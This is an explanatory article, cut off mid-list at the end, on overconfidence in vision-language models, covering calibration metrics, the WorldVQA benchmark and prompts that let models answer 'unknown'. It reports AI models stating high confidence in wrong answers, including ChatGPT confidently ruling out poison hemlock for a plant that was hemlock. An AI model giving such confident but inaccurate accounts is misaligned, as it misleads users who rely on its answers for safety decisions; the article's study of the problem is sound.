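# Overconfidence of visual AI agents on unfamiliar objects, and whether adjusting confidence or adding context reduces it

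## What overconfidence about an image is and how it is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer. People use VLMs, mostly through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to identify plants and animals or interpret medical images. Engineers also build them into larger systems, called visual agents, that search for documents or control robots. A VLM is overconfident when its confidence in its answers is higher than the share of those answers that are correct. The problem is worst with images of things the model cannot name reliably, because its wrong answers about them tend to read exactly like right ones.

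A case from January 2026 shows overconfidence in ordinary use. A woman sent ChatGPT pictures of an unfamiliar plant in her backyard. According to NDTV Profit's *'AI Is So Dangerous'*, the chatbot identified it as carrot foliage and called poison hemlock "highly unlikely". She sent a clearer picture and asked about hemlock directly. ChatGPT ruled it out again, saying the stems lacked hemlock's smooth surface and purple blotches. Her friend, a YouTuber who made the story public, pointed out that the pictures showed both. The plant was poison hemlock, which can kill a person who eats it. When the woman uploaded the same pictures in a separate session, ChatGPT gave the right name, so a simple gap in its knowledge does not explain the first answer. This is one anecdote, told by someone involved in it.

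That answer did not include a confidence score, but the answers in *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) did. The researchers asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with vision, what was on a sheep in a photograph. It answered, with 95% confidence, that the sheep had a tag on its ear. When they added a little noise to the photograph and asked again, it answered that there was nothing unusual, also with 95% confidence.

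### From image to answer

Most VLMs have two main parts, a vision encoder and a language model. The vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers. The language model takes in those numbers alongside the words of the question, then writes the answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text.

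None of these steps compares the new image with the images in the training data, so an unfamiliar object does not trigger an error. The encoder returns numbers for any picture, even television static. The probabilities over the vocabulary always add up to one, so a name that fits badly can still get nearly all of the probability if every other name fits worse. The model outputs "I don't know" only if training or the prompt has made that string of tokens more likely than a name.

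### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An image can be unfamiliar because noise, blur, darkness or heavy compression hides an object that the model names easily in a clean photograph. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, use the established term covariate shift for this, meaning that the look of the images changes while the possible answers stay the same. Camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the field, produce many such images. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested small VLMs on clean photographs and on camera-trap images, and accuracy was 11.5 to 22.3 percentage points lower on the camera-trap images. Accuracy fell at the level of species, genus and family, which suggests that the animals were hard to make out (because of blur, low light or being half out of the frame), since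 a model that only confused close relatives would still get the family right.

Concept shift is a separate problem in which the right answer is not among the categories offered, even though the image may be perfectly clear. Wang and Nalisnick gave a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, a picture of random lines and asked whether the heart trace (ECG) in it was normal or abnormal. The model described a regular rhythm with all the expected waves and answered "normal".

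Rare things are another case, where the image is clear and the right name is available, but the training data probably held few pictures with that name. The small models in the species study identified the aardvark correctly 17.1% of the time and otherwise mistook it for a wide range of unrelated animals. They identified the mule deer correctly only 3.1% of the time, for a different reason: they confused it with a close relative. When they could answer freely, between 5.9% and 9.6% of their answers were properly formed scientific names of animals that do not exist.

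Even large models often fail to name unfamiliar species. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 10,000 photographs of vertebrate species that occur in Colombia, and the model named the exact species in 948 of them (9.5%). It was unlikely to name a species correctly unless iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, had hundreds or thousands of public photographs of that species. The sample deliberately gave obscure genera the same chance of selection as common ones, so 9.5% does not estimate the model's accuracy on a typical tourist's photographs.

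Researchers used to call most of this "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. The term was clear enough for older image classifiers. If a network was trained on ten categories of animals and vehicles, a house number is out of distribution, and anyone can confirm this by looking at the training set. A VLM trained on much of the public web may have seen nearly everything in some form. This is also hard to check, because, as *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark of out-of-distribution images, notes, most leading models are either closed or released with their parameters but not their training data.

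The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) describes one solution, which researchers adopted for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. An image counts as out of distribution if it belongs to none of the classes that the user has named. This definition is workable, but it depends on the user's list rather than on what the model was trained on. A photograph of a dog is out of distribution if the list contains only cats and cars, but adding "dog" to the list puts it in distribution. An aardvark also counts as in distribution if "aardvark" is on the list, however few aardvarks were in the model's training data.

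Some images are unfamiliar on almost any definition. *ICONIC-444* (2026) collects high-resolution industrial pictures of a kind that public web collections rarely if ever contain, and concludes from tests on them that CLIP and similar models cannot serve as general detectors of unfamiliar images. In less clear cases, researchers estimate rarity indirectly. Paez Salamanca counted public photographs. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *WorldVQA*, measured how common a thing's name is in web data and found that harder items had rarer names. Both measures rely on public data, and their link to any model's training data is a reasonable guess.

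### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask for one in the prompt. Stated confidence works with any chatbot and may be the only option with closed models. Borszukovszki and colleagues, for example, had no access to the token probabilities of the three commercial models they tested. But the model generates the number as text, so it is subject to the same tendencies as the rest of the output. Xiong and colleagues, who tested language models without images in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), found that most stated values fell between 80 and 100.

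The confidence a model expresses depends a good deal on the wording of the request. Paez Salamanca's prompt told GPT-5.2 to mark uncertain identifications as low or medium, and the model labelled only 154 of its 10,000 answers "high". This differs greatly from the hemlock conversation and is evidence against the idea that these models always express high confidence. It is less clear whether the labels were useful. Mammals received 109 of the 154 "high" labels, while reptiles, birds, fishes and amphibians together received the other 45, even though species-level accuracy was 17.2% for mammals and 18.9% for reptiles.

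Token probability comes from the model's output layer. A common version, which Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, uses, is the average probability of the tokens in the answer:

c = (1/T) × Σₜ p(yₜ | earlier tokens, image and question)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and yₜ is the token at position t. The score requires no extra computation, but it does require access to the token probabilities. It also measures how likely a particular wording was, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be right. For example, "wild carrot" and "Queen Anne's lace" name the same plant, so the probability is divided between them.

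Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids the wording problem but takes more computation. The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers mean the same thing. The two ChatGPT sessions about the hemlock were an unplanned sample of two, and they disagreed. Wang and Nalisnick tried a variant in which the model describes the image several times. Qwen2.5 7B gave consistent captions for a clean photograph and varied ones for a corrupted copy. But a model's answers can also agree because it lacks knowledge. The captions hardly varied for a galaxy on which human annotators disagreed, probably because the model had learned too little astronomy to generate different interpretations.

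A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal states, the numbers inside its network, to predict whether its answer is right. Researchers train the probe on numbers recorded while the model answers questions with known solutions. This requires access to the network and a stock of labelled answers, and a probe that works on one sort of image may not work on another.

### ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and coverage

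Suppose a system has given n answers. Answer i has a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1, and a mark yᵢ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration is agreement between the two: of the answers given at 0.8, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from that. It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, commonly ten, and compares the accuracy in each bin Bₘ with the average confidence there:

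ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − average confidence(Bₘ)|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. Because ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, underconfidence raises it as much as overconfidence does, so a high ECE alone does not show the direction of the error.

The Brier score does without bins and takes the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

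Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A system that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not its answers are correct, so a score above 0.25 is worse than that of a system whose confidence carries no information.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

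AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

A score of 0.5 means that the confidence is useless for telling right from wrong, and 1 means perfect separation.

An invented example shows the difference between ECE and AUROC. A system gives 100 answers, all with a confidence of 0.95, and 45 are right. All the answers fall in one bin, with a gap of 0.95 − 0.45, so ECE is 0.50. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Changing the confidence of all 100 answers to 0.45 lowers ECE to 0, which is perfect calibration, but AUROC stays at 0.5 because the confidence scores still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

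System B also gets 45 out of 100 right, but it gives 50 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 0.6, of which 5 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. Each group has half the answers, so ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.30. For AUROC, there are 45 × 55 = 2,475 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 40 × 45 = 1,800 of them, and the two are tied in 625. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (1,800 + 312.5) / 2,475, or about 0.85.

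| System | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy when it answers only its most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all answers at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.498 | 0.50 | 45% on average |
| A, relabelled 0.45 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 | 45% on average |
| B, at 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.255 | 0.85 | 80% |
| B, relabelled 0.8 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.85 | 80% |

B is the better system for almost any practical purpose, even though the relabelled A has a better ECE and a slightly better Brier score than the original B. A person with time to check 50 answers could find 45 of the 55 errors by checking the answers B scored 0.6. With A, they could do no better than picking at random, which would find 27 or 28. B's miscalibration is also easy to repair, as the last row shows, but no relabelling that treats equal scores equally can make A's scores separate correct answers from errors.

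The last column of the table depends on abstention, where a system may decline to answer. The share of questions it answers is its coverage, and accuracy on those questions usually matters more than overall accuracy. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage. If the confidence scores are useful, it also raises accuracy on the answered questions, but with A's scores that accuracy stays at 45% at every threshold. Researchers often plot this trade-off across thresholds as a risk-coverage curve.

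Real models do produce numbers like these. Ferdous tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on four-choice questions about 100 food photographs, both clean and with 18 kinds and degrees of damage. The model's stated confidence had an excellent ECE of 0.011 but an AUROC of only 0.56. Token probability on the same answers had a worse ECE, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95. As with the relabelled A, stated confidence scored this way because the model was right about 90% of the time and stated about 0.9 nearly every time.

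The Brier score can mislead in the same way. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested ChatGPT and Gemini on reading heart traces for signs of a blocked artery. Gemini's stated confidence averaged 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, and its Brier score was 0.400, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. ChatGPT's score was much better, at 0.230, but its confidence averaged 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong, a gap of 2.4 points. Most of its advantage seems to come from stating lower confidence overall, and those numbers would have given a doctor little help in deciding which readings to double-check.

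### Earlier work and proposed causes

Concern about overconfident image models predates VLMs. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that deep image classifiers were poorly calibrated, unlike networks from a decade earlier, and that temperature scaling, a simple rescaling of confidence after training, corrected much of the problem. Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues reported that uncertainty estimates get worse when test images differ from the training images. There was some hope that larger models would solve this. Wang and Nalisnick describe 2021 studies by Fort and by Minderer and their colleagues, which found that larger models were better at detecting foreign images and better calibrated on altered ones.

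When Ferdous moved from the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL to the 7-billion-parameter version, both compressed to 4-bit precision, the average AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.98 for token probability but only from 0.61 to 0.69 for stated confidence. The kind of training may matter as much as size. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured stated confidence on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images. It found an ECE of 0.321 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.047 for o3, which OpenAI trained to reason with images. The accuracy of o3 was 8.7 points higher, far too little to account for the 27-point gap in ECE.

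The cause of this overconfidence has not been established. One hypothesis is that training rewards answering. Companies tune VLMs to follow instructions, and a model told to choose between "normal" and "abnormal" will choose one, as Wang and Nalisnick showed with random lines. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training data contains too few examples of "I don't know" and that the tuning process favours assertive answers, but they offer this only as a likely explanation, without an experiment to separate the two causes. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports that as pairs of animal photographs became harder to tell apart, models of many families and sizes answered more affirmatively instead of more cautiously. This is consistent with a bias towards assertiveness, but a model without that bias might also call similar photographs a match if it is poor at telling images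 apart.

Another proposed cause is that the model answers from language habits, choosing what usually goes with the question and giving the image little weight. The most direct evidence comes from *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026), which blurred the part of each image that the question was about and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, the probabilities barely changed on 40% to 97% of the samples. Zhang then took 83 samples on which one of the models had hardly reacted and trained a probe on each model's vision encoder to tell blurred images from clean ones. The probes were 72% to 79% accurate, yet the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the samples. Some of the wrong answers that stayed the same after blurring had token probabilities above 0.99.

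So information about the image reached the encoder but not the answer. The probes do not show that the encoder had the right name available, because detecting blur is much easier than recognising an object. The share of unchanged answers also fell to about 6% when Zhang blurred the whole image for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. That model was therefore using the picture, and it may have filled much of the gap from the object's surroundings rather than from language habits alone. *VL-Calibration* (2026) allows for more than one cause by asking a model for two confidence scores, one for what it saw and one for its reasoning.

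### Measurement or testimony

All of these measures treat a confidence score like a thermometer reading, to be checked against the facts. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that this is a category error for stated confidence. On this view, "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, like a witness's report, and should be judged by different standards. A good witness can give reasons, has confidence that fits those reasons, and becomes less confident when something undermines them. The paper illustrates the point by testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 images under noise, partial covering, challenges in text and empty pressure. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but its confidence stayed near the maximum even when mild damage to the images weakened the evidence it cited.

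Thirty images is a small trial, and high confidence under mild damage is not always a fault, since the object may still be easy to recognise. Severe damage makes a better test. Ferdous's *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy dropped from 0.99 to 0.22 on very dark photographs, while its stated confidence was 0.87. *Bigger or Cheaper?*, dated a day later, reports an accuracy of 0.60 for the same model in the darkest condition, perhaps because of changes in prompting or scoring, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Token probability also hardly changed on the very dark photographs in the first study, and its AUROC there was 0.62, with a margin of error that included chance.

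*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) gives the objection firmer support. It tested whether the confidence Qwen3-VL models output depends on the visual description and reasoning they have just written. Training for calibration lowered ECE without strengthening that dependence, which was weakest for the visual description. A model can therefore learn to output confidence scores that are right on average but depend little on its description of the image.

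Whatever stated confidence is in theory, a system that answers when it is above 0.9 and calls a human when it is below is using it as a measurement, so it should be tested on whether it separates right answers from wrong ones. Token probability can pass this test. Ferdous set a threshold on it so that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL would answer 90% of clean photographs, then kept the threshold fixed. On the darkest photographs, the model answered only 39%, all correctly. Under the same rule, the compressed 2-billion-parameter version gave wrong answers on 12% of all photographs with severe glare. Stated confidence would have been a poor basis for deciding when to answer, even for the larger model, because its AUROC in low light was between 0.51 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

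## Naming rare things: the WorldVQA benchmark

WorldVQA tests whether a VLM can name both common and rare things in clear pictures. Zhou and colleagues at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, released it in January 2026. The benchmark has 3,500 questions, 64% of them in English and the rest in Chinese. A typical one is "What bird is in the picture?", where the answer is a chestnut shortwing. Others ask for a landmark, a video-game character or the model of an aircraft. The researchers left out questions that require arithmetic, reading text in the image or recalling a further fact about the thing shown. A wrong answer therefore usually means that the model failed to name the thing, and blur or darkness is unlikely to be the reason because the pictures are clear.

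### How Moonshot AI built the questions

Ten annotators picked things from nine categories, found pictures of them on the web and wrote the questions. They rejected pictures with labels or watermarks that gave the answer away. An answer has to be as specific as the reference answer, so "dog" counts as wrong for a Bichon Frise. Without this rule, a model could score well by giving safe, vague names.

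A model might also have memorised a particular picture along with its caption. To reduce that risk, the researchers computed a numerical fingerprint of each picture and compared it with those of pictures in LAION and Common Crawl, two huge public collections of web material. If the similarity exceeded 0.95, they replaced the picture with a new one of the same thing, usually from a video. This removes near-copies of public web images, but it can't rule out copies in a company's private training data.

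Google's Gemini 3 Pro model then checked whether each picture supported the answer paired with it, and a person who had not seen the answer tried the question.

The researchers rated each question's difficulty by how many of five leading models, unnamed in the paper, answered it correctly. They discarded questions that all five got right, and rated the rest hard if no model was right, medium if one or two were, and easy if more than three were. The paper does not give the rating for exactly three, though "easy" seems likely. They also removed some easy questions at random. The final set is 31% easy, 41% medium and 28% hard.

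To check whether these ratings follow rarity, Zhou and colleagues looked up how common each name was in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a project that built an open collection of captioned web images. Easy items clustered among the most common names, medium items peaked at rarer names, and hard items peaked at still rarer ones. The researchers conclude that difficulty comes from scarce knowledge and not from ambiguous pictures. The pattern supports a link with rarity, but the paper shows it with fitted curves and gives no correlation coefficient. Some rare things may also be hard for other reasons, such as having close lookalikes.

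### Accuracy, and how seldom models declined

The overall scores exclude pictures of people, because closed models often refuse to identify them. That leaves about 3,000 questions. An open model from OpenAI graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 157 of the 160 answers they checked.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 47.4% of the questions correctly, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 46.3%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 36.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 28.0%. The paper identifies nature and culture as weak areas, but Gemini 3 Pro did worst on geography and Claude Opus 4.5 on entertainment.

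Most models rarely declined to answer. Gemini 3 Pro declined 0.6% of the questions, Kimi K2.5 2.1% and GPT-5.2 5.4%, while Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct answered every question and got 23.5% right. The prompt asked for as much detail as possible and did not mention declining, so these rates show what the models do by default. GPT-5.1 declined most often, at 16.3%, but 71% of the answers it did give were wrong, so Zhou and colleagues are too generous when they describe it as answering "only when certain".

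### What the models said about their own answers

In a separate run, the researchers asked five models for a "best guess" and a confidence score from 0 to 100%. They report the expected calibration error (ECE) and a "weighted average slope", which is ideally 1. In the table below, accuracy comes from the main run, and the last column is a rough estimate of average confidence, calculated by adding accuracy and ECE. The estimate holds if a model is overconfident at every confidence level and about as accurate in both runs.

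| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Slope | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 37.9% | 0.550 | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 44.0% | 0.541 | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 42.3% | 0.396 | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 23.5% | 69.0% | 0.252 | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | not given | 64.8% | 0.261 | – |

The Thinking version of Qwen3-VL writes out its reasoning before it answers, but its ECE was only about 4 points better than the Instruct version's. Xuan and colleagues found a much larger difference between GPT-4.1 and o3 on college-level questions. Reasoning may help a model more in judging an argument than in judging whether it has recognised a bird, though the two comparisons involve different companies' models and training.

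Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was the only one of the five models to make real use of low confidence scores, yet it has a worse slope than Gemini 3 Pro. This is probably because the slope is a ratio of accuracy to confidence. The paper gives no formula, and Moonshot AI's *Introducing WorldVQA* describes the slope only as the "correlation and sensitivity" between accuracy and confidence. But dividing each model's accuracy by its estimated average confidence gives 0.55 for Kimi K2.5, 0.52 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.37 for GPT-5.1 and 0.25 for Qwen3-VL Instruct, all close to the reported slopes. GPT-5.1 stated lower confidence than Gemini 3 Pro, but it was right only about half as often, so its ratio was lower.

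If the slope instead measures how fast accuracy rises with confidence, the two results are still compatible, because a model can use the whole confidence scale even if its accuracy rises only slowly.

Zhou and colleagues call GPT-5.1's confidence estimates more honest. That would be fair if the model assigned low confidence mostly to its wrong answers, but neither ECE nor a ratio of averages can show whether it did. The paper does not report AUROC, which would measure this.

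When Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence on this benchmark, it was right at most about 56% of the time. This limit can be calculated from the published figures. The model answered 47.4% of all questions correctly and stated at least 95% confidence in over 85% of cases. Even if every correct answer was in this high-confidence group, the group's accuracy would be at most 47.4 / 85, or about 56%.

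### How much of the gap comes from the benchmark's design

Discarding the questions that all five models got right widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, and it could create one even for a perfectly calibrated model. For example, a model might answer 100 questions at 80% confidence and get 80 right. If the benchmark's makers discard 60 of those 80 because every other model also got them right, the model is right on 20 of the remaining 40, which is 50% accuracy at 80% confidence. Removing some of the easy questions has a similar effect.

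This could account for a good part of the average gap, but it is very unlikely to account for Gemini 3 Pro's result. Gemini gave about 2,550 of its 3,000 answers with at least 95% confidence, and at least 1,100 or so of those were wrong. If such answers had been 95% accurate before the filtering, there would have been more than 22,000 of them, and the makers would have had to discard about 20,000 correct ones. The paper does not report how many questions they discarded, but 20,000 is hard to believe for a set that ten people assembled by hand.

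The filtering also makes comparisons between models less reliable. Hard questions make up 28% of the benchmark, and a question counted as hard only if all five models used to rate difficulty failed it. Any of those five that appears in the results is therefore at a disadvantage compared with the other models.

The "best guess" instruction explains why a model offers a name it is unsure of, but not why it reports high confidence, since a guess can come with a confidence of 10%. The instruction also changed little for Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL Instruct, which hardly ever declined to answer without it. GPT-5.1 is the exception, since the instruction probably led it to answer many questions it would otherwise have declined. Those answers may account for some of its low scores, but it is unclear whether they raised or lowered its ECE.

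Requiring specific names probably inflates the gap too. If a model answers "a flower" with 98% confidence, its confidence is justified, but the grader marks the answer wrong because the reference answer is a species. Zhou and colleagues say such answers were frequent on questions about nature and culture, but they give no count. Some questions also leave the required level of detail unclear. One asks what style of bag a picture shows, and the expected answer is "shell bag". But the prompt asked for as much detail as possible, so a model that gave a vague name was not following it fully.

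Moonshot's own model, Kimi, has the lowest ECE of the five, but this result calls for some caution. The company drew the first list of things from its internal word lists and used Kimi and GPT to generate more, which may have favoured things Kimi can recognise. Gemini 3 Pro may also have had an advantage, because Moonshot used it to help check the pictures.

ByteDance Seed, a rival developer, has repeated part of the accuracy test. Its *Seed2.0* reports 47.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 36.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, both within 0.2 points of Moonshot's figures, and 26.3% for GPT-5.2, a little below Moonshot's 28.0%. *Kimi-K2.5*, Moonshot AI's notes on its model of that name, reports that GPT-5.2 returned nothing on about 10% of items in the company's vision tests and that these counted as wrong, so 28.0% could be too low. ByteDance's result suggests that it is not a serious underestimate.

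ByteDance did not test Kimi K2.5, however, and it published no calibration figures. Only Moonshot's run therefore supports the claim that Kimi K2.5 is the best calibrated, and its lead over GPT-5.1 is only 4.4 points, with no margin of error given. The evidence that all five models were overconfident on these questions is much stronger. The gaps are large, and Moonshot had no reason to exaggerate the 38-point gap it found for its own model. But Gemini 3 Pro's ECE of 44% on WorldVQA does not estimate how overconfident it would be about an ordinary holiday photograph.

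### Later models

Accuracy has risen since January 2026, though not for every model. A later version of ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* reports that an upgraded Seed2.0 Lite reached 50.2% in April. It also reports 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, lower than ByteDance's earlier figure for Gemini 3 Pro, and 30.2% for GPT-5.4.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), published in July, lists results for "WorldVQA ForceAnswer", which appears to be a version that requires an answer. Claude Fable 5 scored 56.7%, with a fallback model for requests it refused. Kimi K3 scored 51.0%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 41.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 39.1%. These figures are not strictly comparable with the January ones, because forcing an answer can only raise the scores of models that used to decline. LLM Reference, a site that collects developers' scores, lists a top result of 58.1%, from May. It also lists about 56% for Kimi K2.6, higher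 than Moonshot's score for the newer K3, so the test settings probably differ.

The developers of all these later models published only accuracy on WorldVQA, with no ECE or stated confidence. The leaderboard on the benchmark's official site, Moonshot AI's *Measuring Atomic World Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models*, lists accuracy and related scores but not calibration. The published WorldVQA results therefore don't show whether the models of the second half of 2026 are still as overconfident about rare things.

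Higher accuracy alone can lower a model's ECE, even if the model is no better at telling which of its names are wrong. If a model's average confidence stayed at Gemini 3 Pro's estimated 91.4% while its accuracy rose to 56.7%, its ECE would fall from 44% to about 35%.

### Whether reasoning helps a model find the name

A model can misidentify something in a picture and still know facts about it. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) studied four open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers first tested them on ViQuAE, a set of questions that require a model to recognise something in a picture and then recall a fact about it. On average, 76.3% of the errors involved recognising the wrong thing. When the researchers replaced the picture with the name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly, so they usually knew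 the fact. They may still not have known what the thing looked like, since a model can have read a great deal about a building without having seen many pictures of it.

The next experiment addressed that problem by using only questions that a model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, so the model could recognise the thing at least some of the time. The researchers took a line of reasoning that had ended in a wrong name, cut it off just before the first wrong suggestion, inserted a sentence and let the model continue. A general description of the picture raised accuracy by 2.1 points compared with inserting nothing. A distinctive clue, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised it by 13.3 points. The clue still added 7.2 points when inserted after the wrong suggestion, but the description did not help there.

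However, the stronger OpenAI model that proposed the clues was given the answer, and the researchers kept a clue only if another model could work out the name from it without the picture. The experiment shows that the right detail helps a model recall a name, but finding that detail unaided is harder.

Min and colleagues then trained two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to look for such details. Their method, ClueRL, rewards a model for correct answers and gives an extra reward to the words in its reasoning that state a clue. On WorldVQA's English questions, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 19.0% for the smaller model and from 20.5% to 22.3% for the larger. Rewarding correct answers alone gave 18.3% and 21.1%, so the extra reward added about a point. Only 30.4% of the questions had a picture with a usable clue, and both models gained 2.3 points on those. On the rest, they gained 1.0 and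 1.5 points.

These gains are in accuracy, and the study did not measure confidence. But its results suggest that comparing repeated answers could reveal some of the uncertainty that a single confident answer hides, because the models named some things correctly in only a few of eight attempts. After ClueRL training, the larger model named 794 of 2,264 pictures from two other benchmarks correctly in all eight attempts, up from 693 before. If the training also made its wrong names more consistent, comparing attempts would be less useful for detecting errors.

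## Letting a model answer "unknown"

Most models in the WorldVQA tests almost never declined to identify a picture, but the prompt did not tell them they could. In May 2025, Wang and Nalisnick tested how much that permission matters by asking six VLMs from 2024 and early 2025 to sort pictures into categories, with a sentence added to the prompt that allowed the answer "unknown".

### Noisy pictures and pictures outside the list

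The ten categories came from CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The researchers took 1,000 photographs of these categories from the much larger ImageNet collection and damaged them to different degrees with noise, blur and other distortions. In the basic prompt, they told the model that the picture belonged to one of the ten categories and asked it to reason step by step and pick a label. In the extra sentence, they told it to return "unknown" if the picture was too ambiguous to classify with confidence.

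One picture showed a cat under heavy noise. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.2 11B called it a dog, and two small Qwen models answered "person" and "automobile". Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini replied that none of the categories applied, although the prompt had not offered that option. With the extra sentence, all six models answered "unknown".

In the paper's curves for the full set, accuracy without the sentence fell sharply as the noise increased, even for the larger models. With the sentence, the models declined more pictures as the noise increased, and their accuracy on the pictures they still labelled was much higher, close to perfect in several settings. Declining at random would have left that accuracy unchanged, so the models must have declined mostly pictures they would have got wrong. The sentence improved accuracy by making the models answer fewer questions, without helping them recognise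 anything new.

In a second test, the models sorted 3,000 undamaged ImageNet pictures, 1,200 of which belonged to none of the ten categories. The prompt always allowed "unknown", so this test measures how well the models do with that option but not how much the option helps. A third test used 1,000 real heart traces (ECGs), half normal and half abnormal, and 500 pictures of random lines.

In the table below, recall is the share of out-of-place pictures the model declined, and precision is the share of declined pictures that were out of place. The last column is the approximate number of real heart traces each model declined, calculated from the other figures.

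| Model | Ten categories: precision | Ten categories: recall | Heart traces: precision | Heart traces: recall | Real traces declined, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.991 | 0.718 | 0.698 | 0.308 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.964 | 0.757 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.993 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 1.000 | 336 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.972 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.398 | 1.000 | 756 |
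| GPT-4o-mini | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.360 | 1.000 | 889 |

On everyday pictures, all six models rarely answered "unknown" when they should have given a label. But the three weakest models labelled between 22% and 28% of the pictures that fit no category, while the other three labelled 1% to 3% of them.

Wang and Nalisnick attribute the original failure to the models following instructions too strictly. The best evidence is Qwen 2.5 3B, which called random lines a normal heart trace when the prompt did not let it decline. When allowed to decline, it wrote that the lines did not resemble a heart trace and answered "unknown", so it could already tell the difference.

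Some models also needed to write out their reasoning before permission to answer "unknown" had much effect. When the prompt asked for the label alone, recall on the ten-category test fell from 0.757 to 0.215 for Qwen 2 7B and from 0.718 to 0.492 for Llama. Asking for a caption first raised recall to about 0.9 for both. The largest Qwen model and GPT-4o-mini did equally well either way.

### Heart traces and galaxies

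The heart-trace results are much more uneven. GPT-4o-mini answered "unknown" for every picture of random lines, but also for almost nine in ten real traces. Qwen 2 7B, an older and smaller model, separated real traces from random lines almost perfectly.

These results don't show that Qwen 2 7B is the better model for reading heart traces. The prompt told the models to answer "unknown" if a picture did not look like a heart trace or if they could not classify it. A model that recognised a heart trace but couldn't classify it should therefore have answered "unknown", yet the scoring counted this as an error. The paper does not report how often the "normal" and "abnormal" labels were right, so Qwen 2 7B may have been guessing on every trace it classified.

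Letting models answer "unknown" improved their accuracy at classifying galaxies only marginally. The researchers took 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape, and asked the models to choose one of four shapes or answer "unknown". The volunteers' votes show which images are ambiguous, and the models' accuracy dropped as the volunteers disagreed more. The option to answer "unknown" helped little because the models did not pick out the ambiguous images.

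Wang and Nalisnick think the models lacked the knowledge of galaxy shapes needed to recognize ambiguous cases. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because it instructed the models to put each galaxy into "exactly one" of the four categories before offering "unknown". The prompt for everyday pictures was less strict. But a separate test that did not require a category supports the researchers' explanation.

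### Caption diversity

That test measures how much a model's descriptions of an image vary. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model for a short description of the image 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
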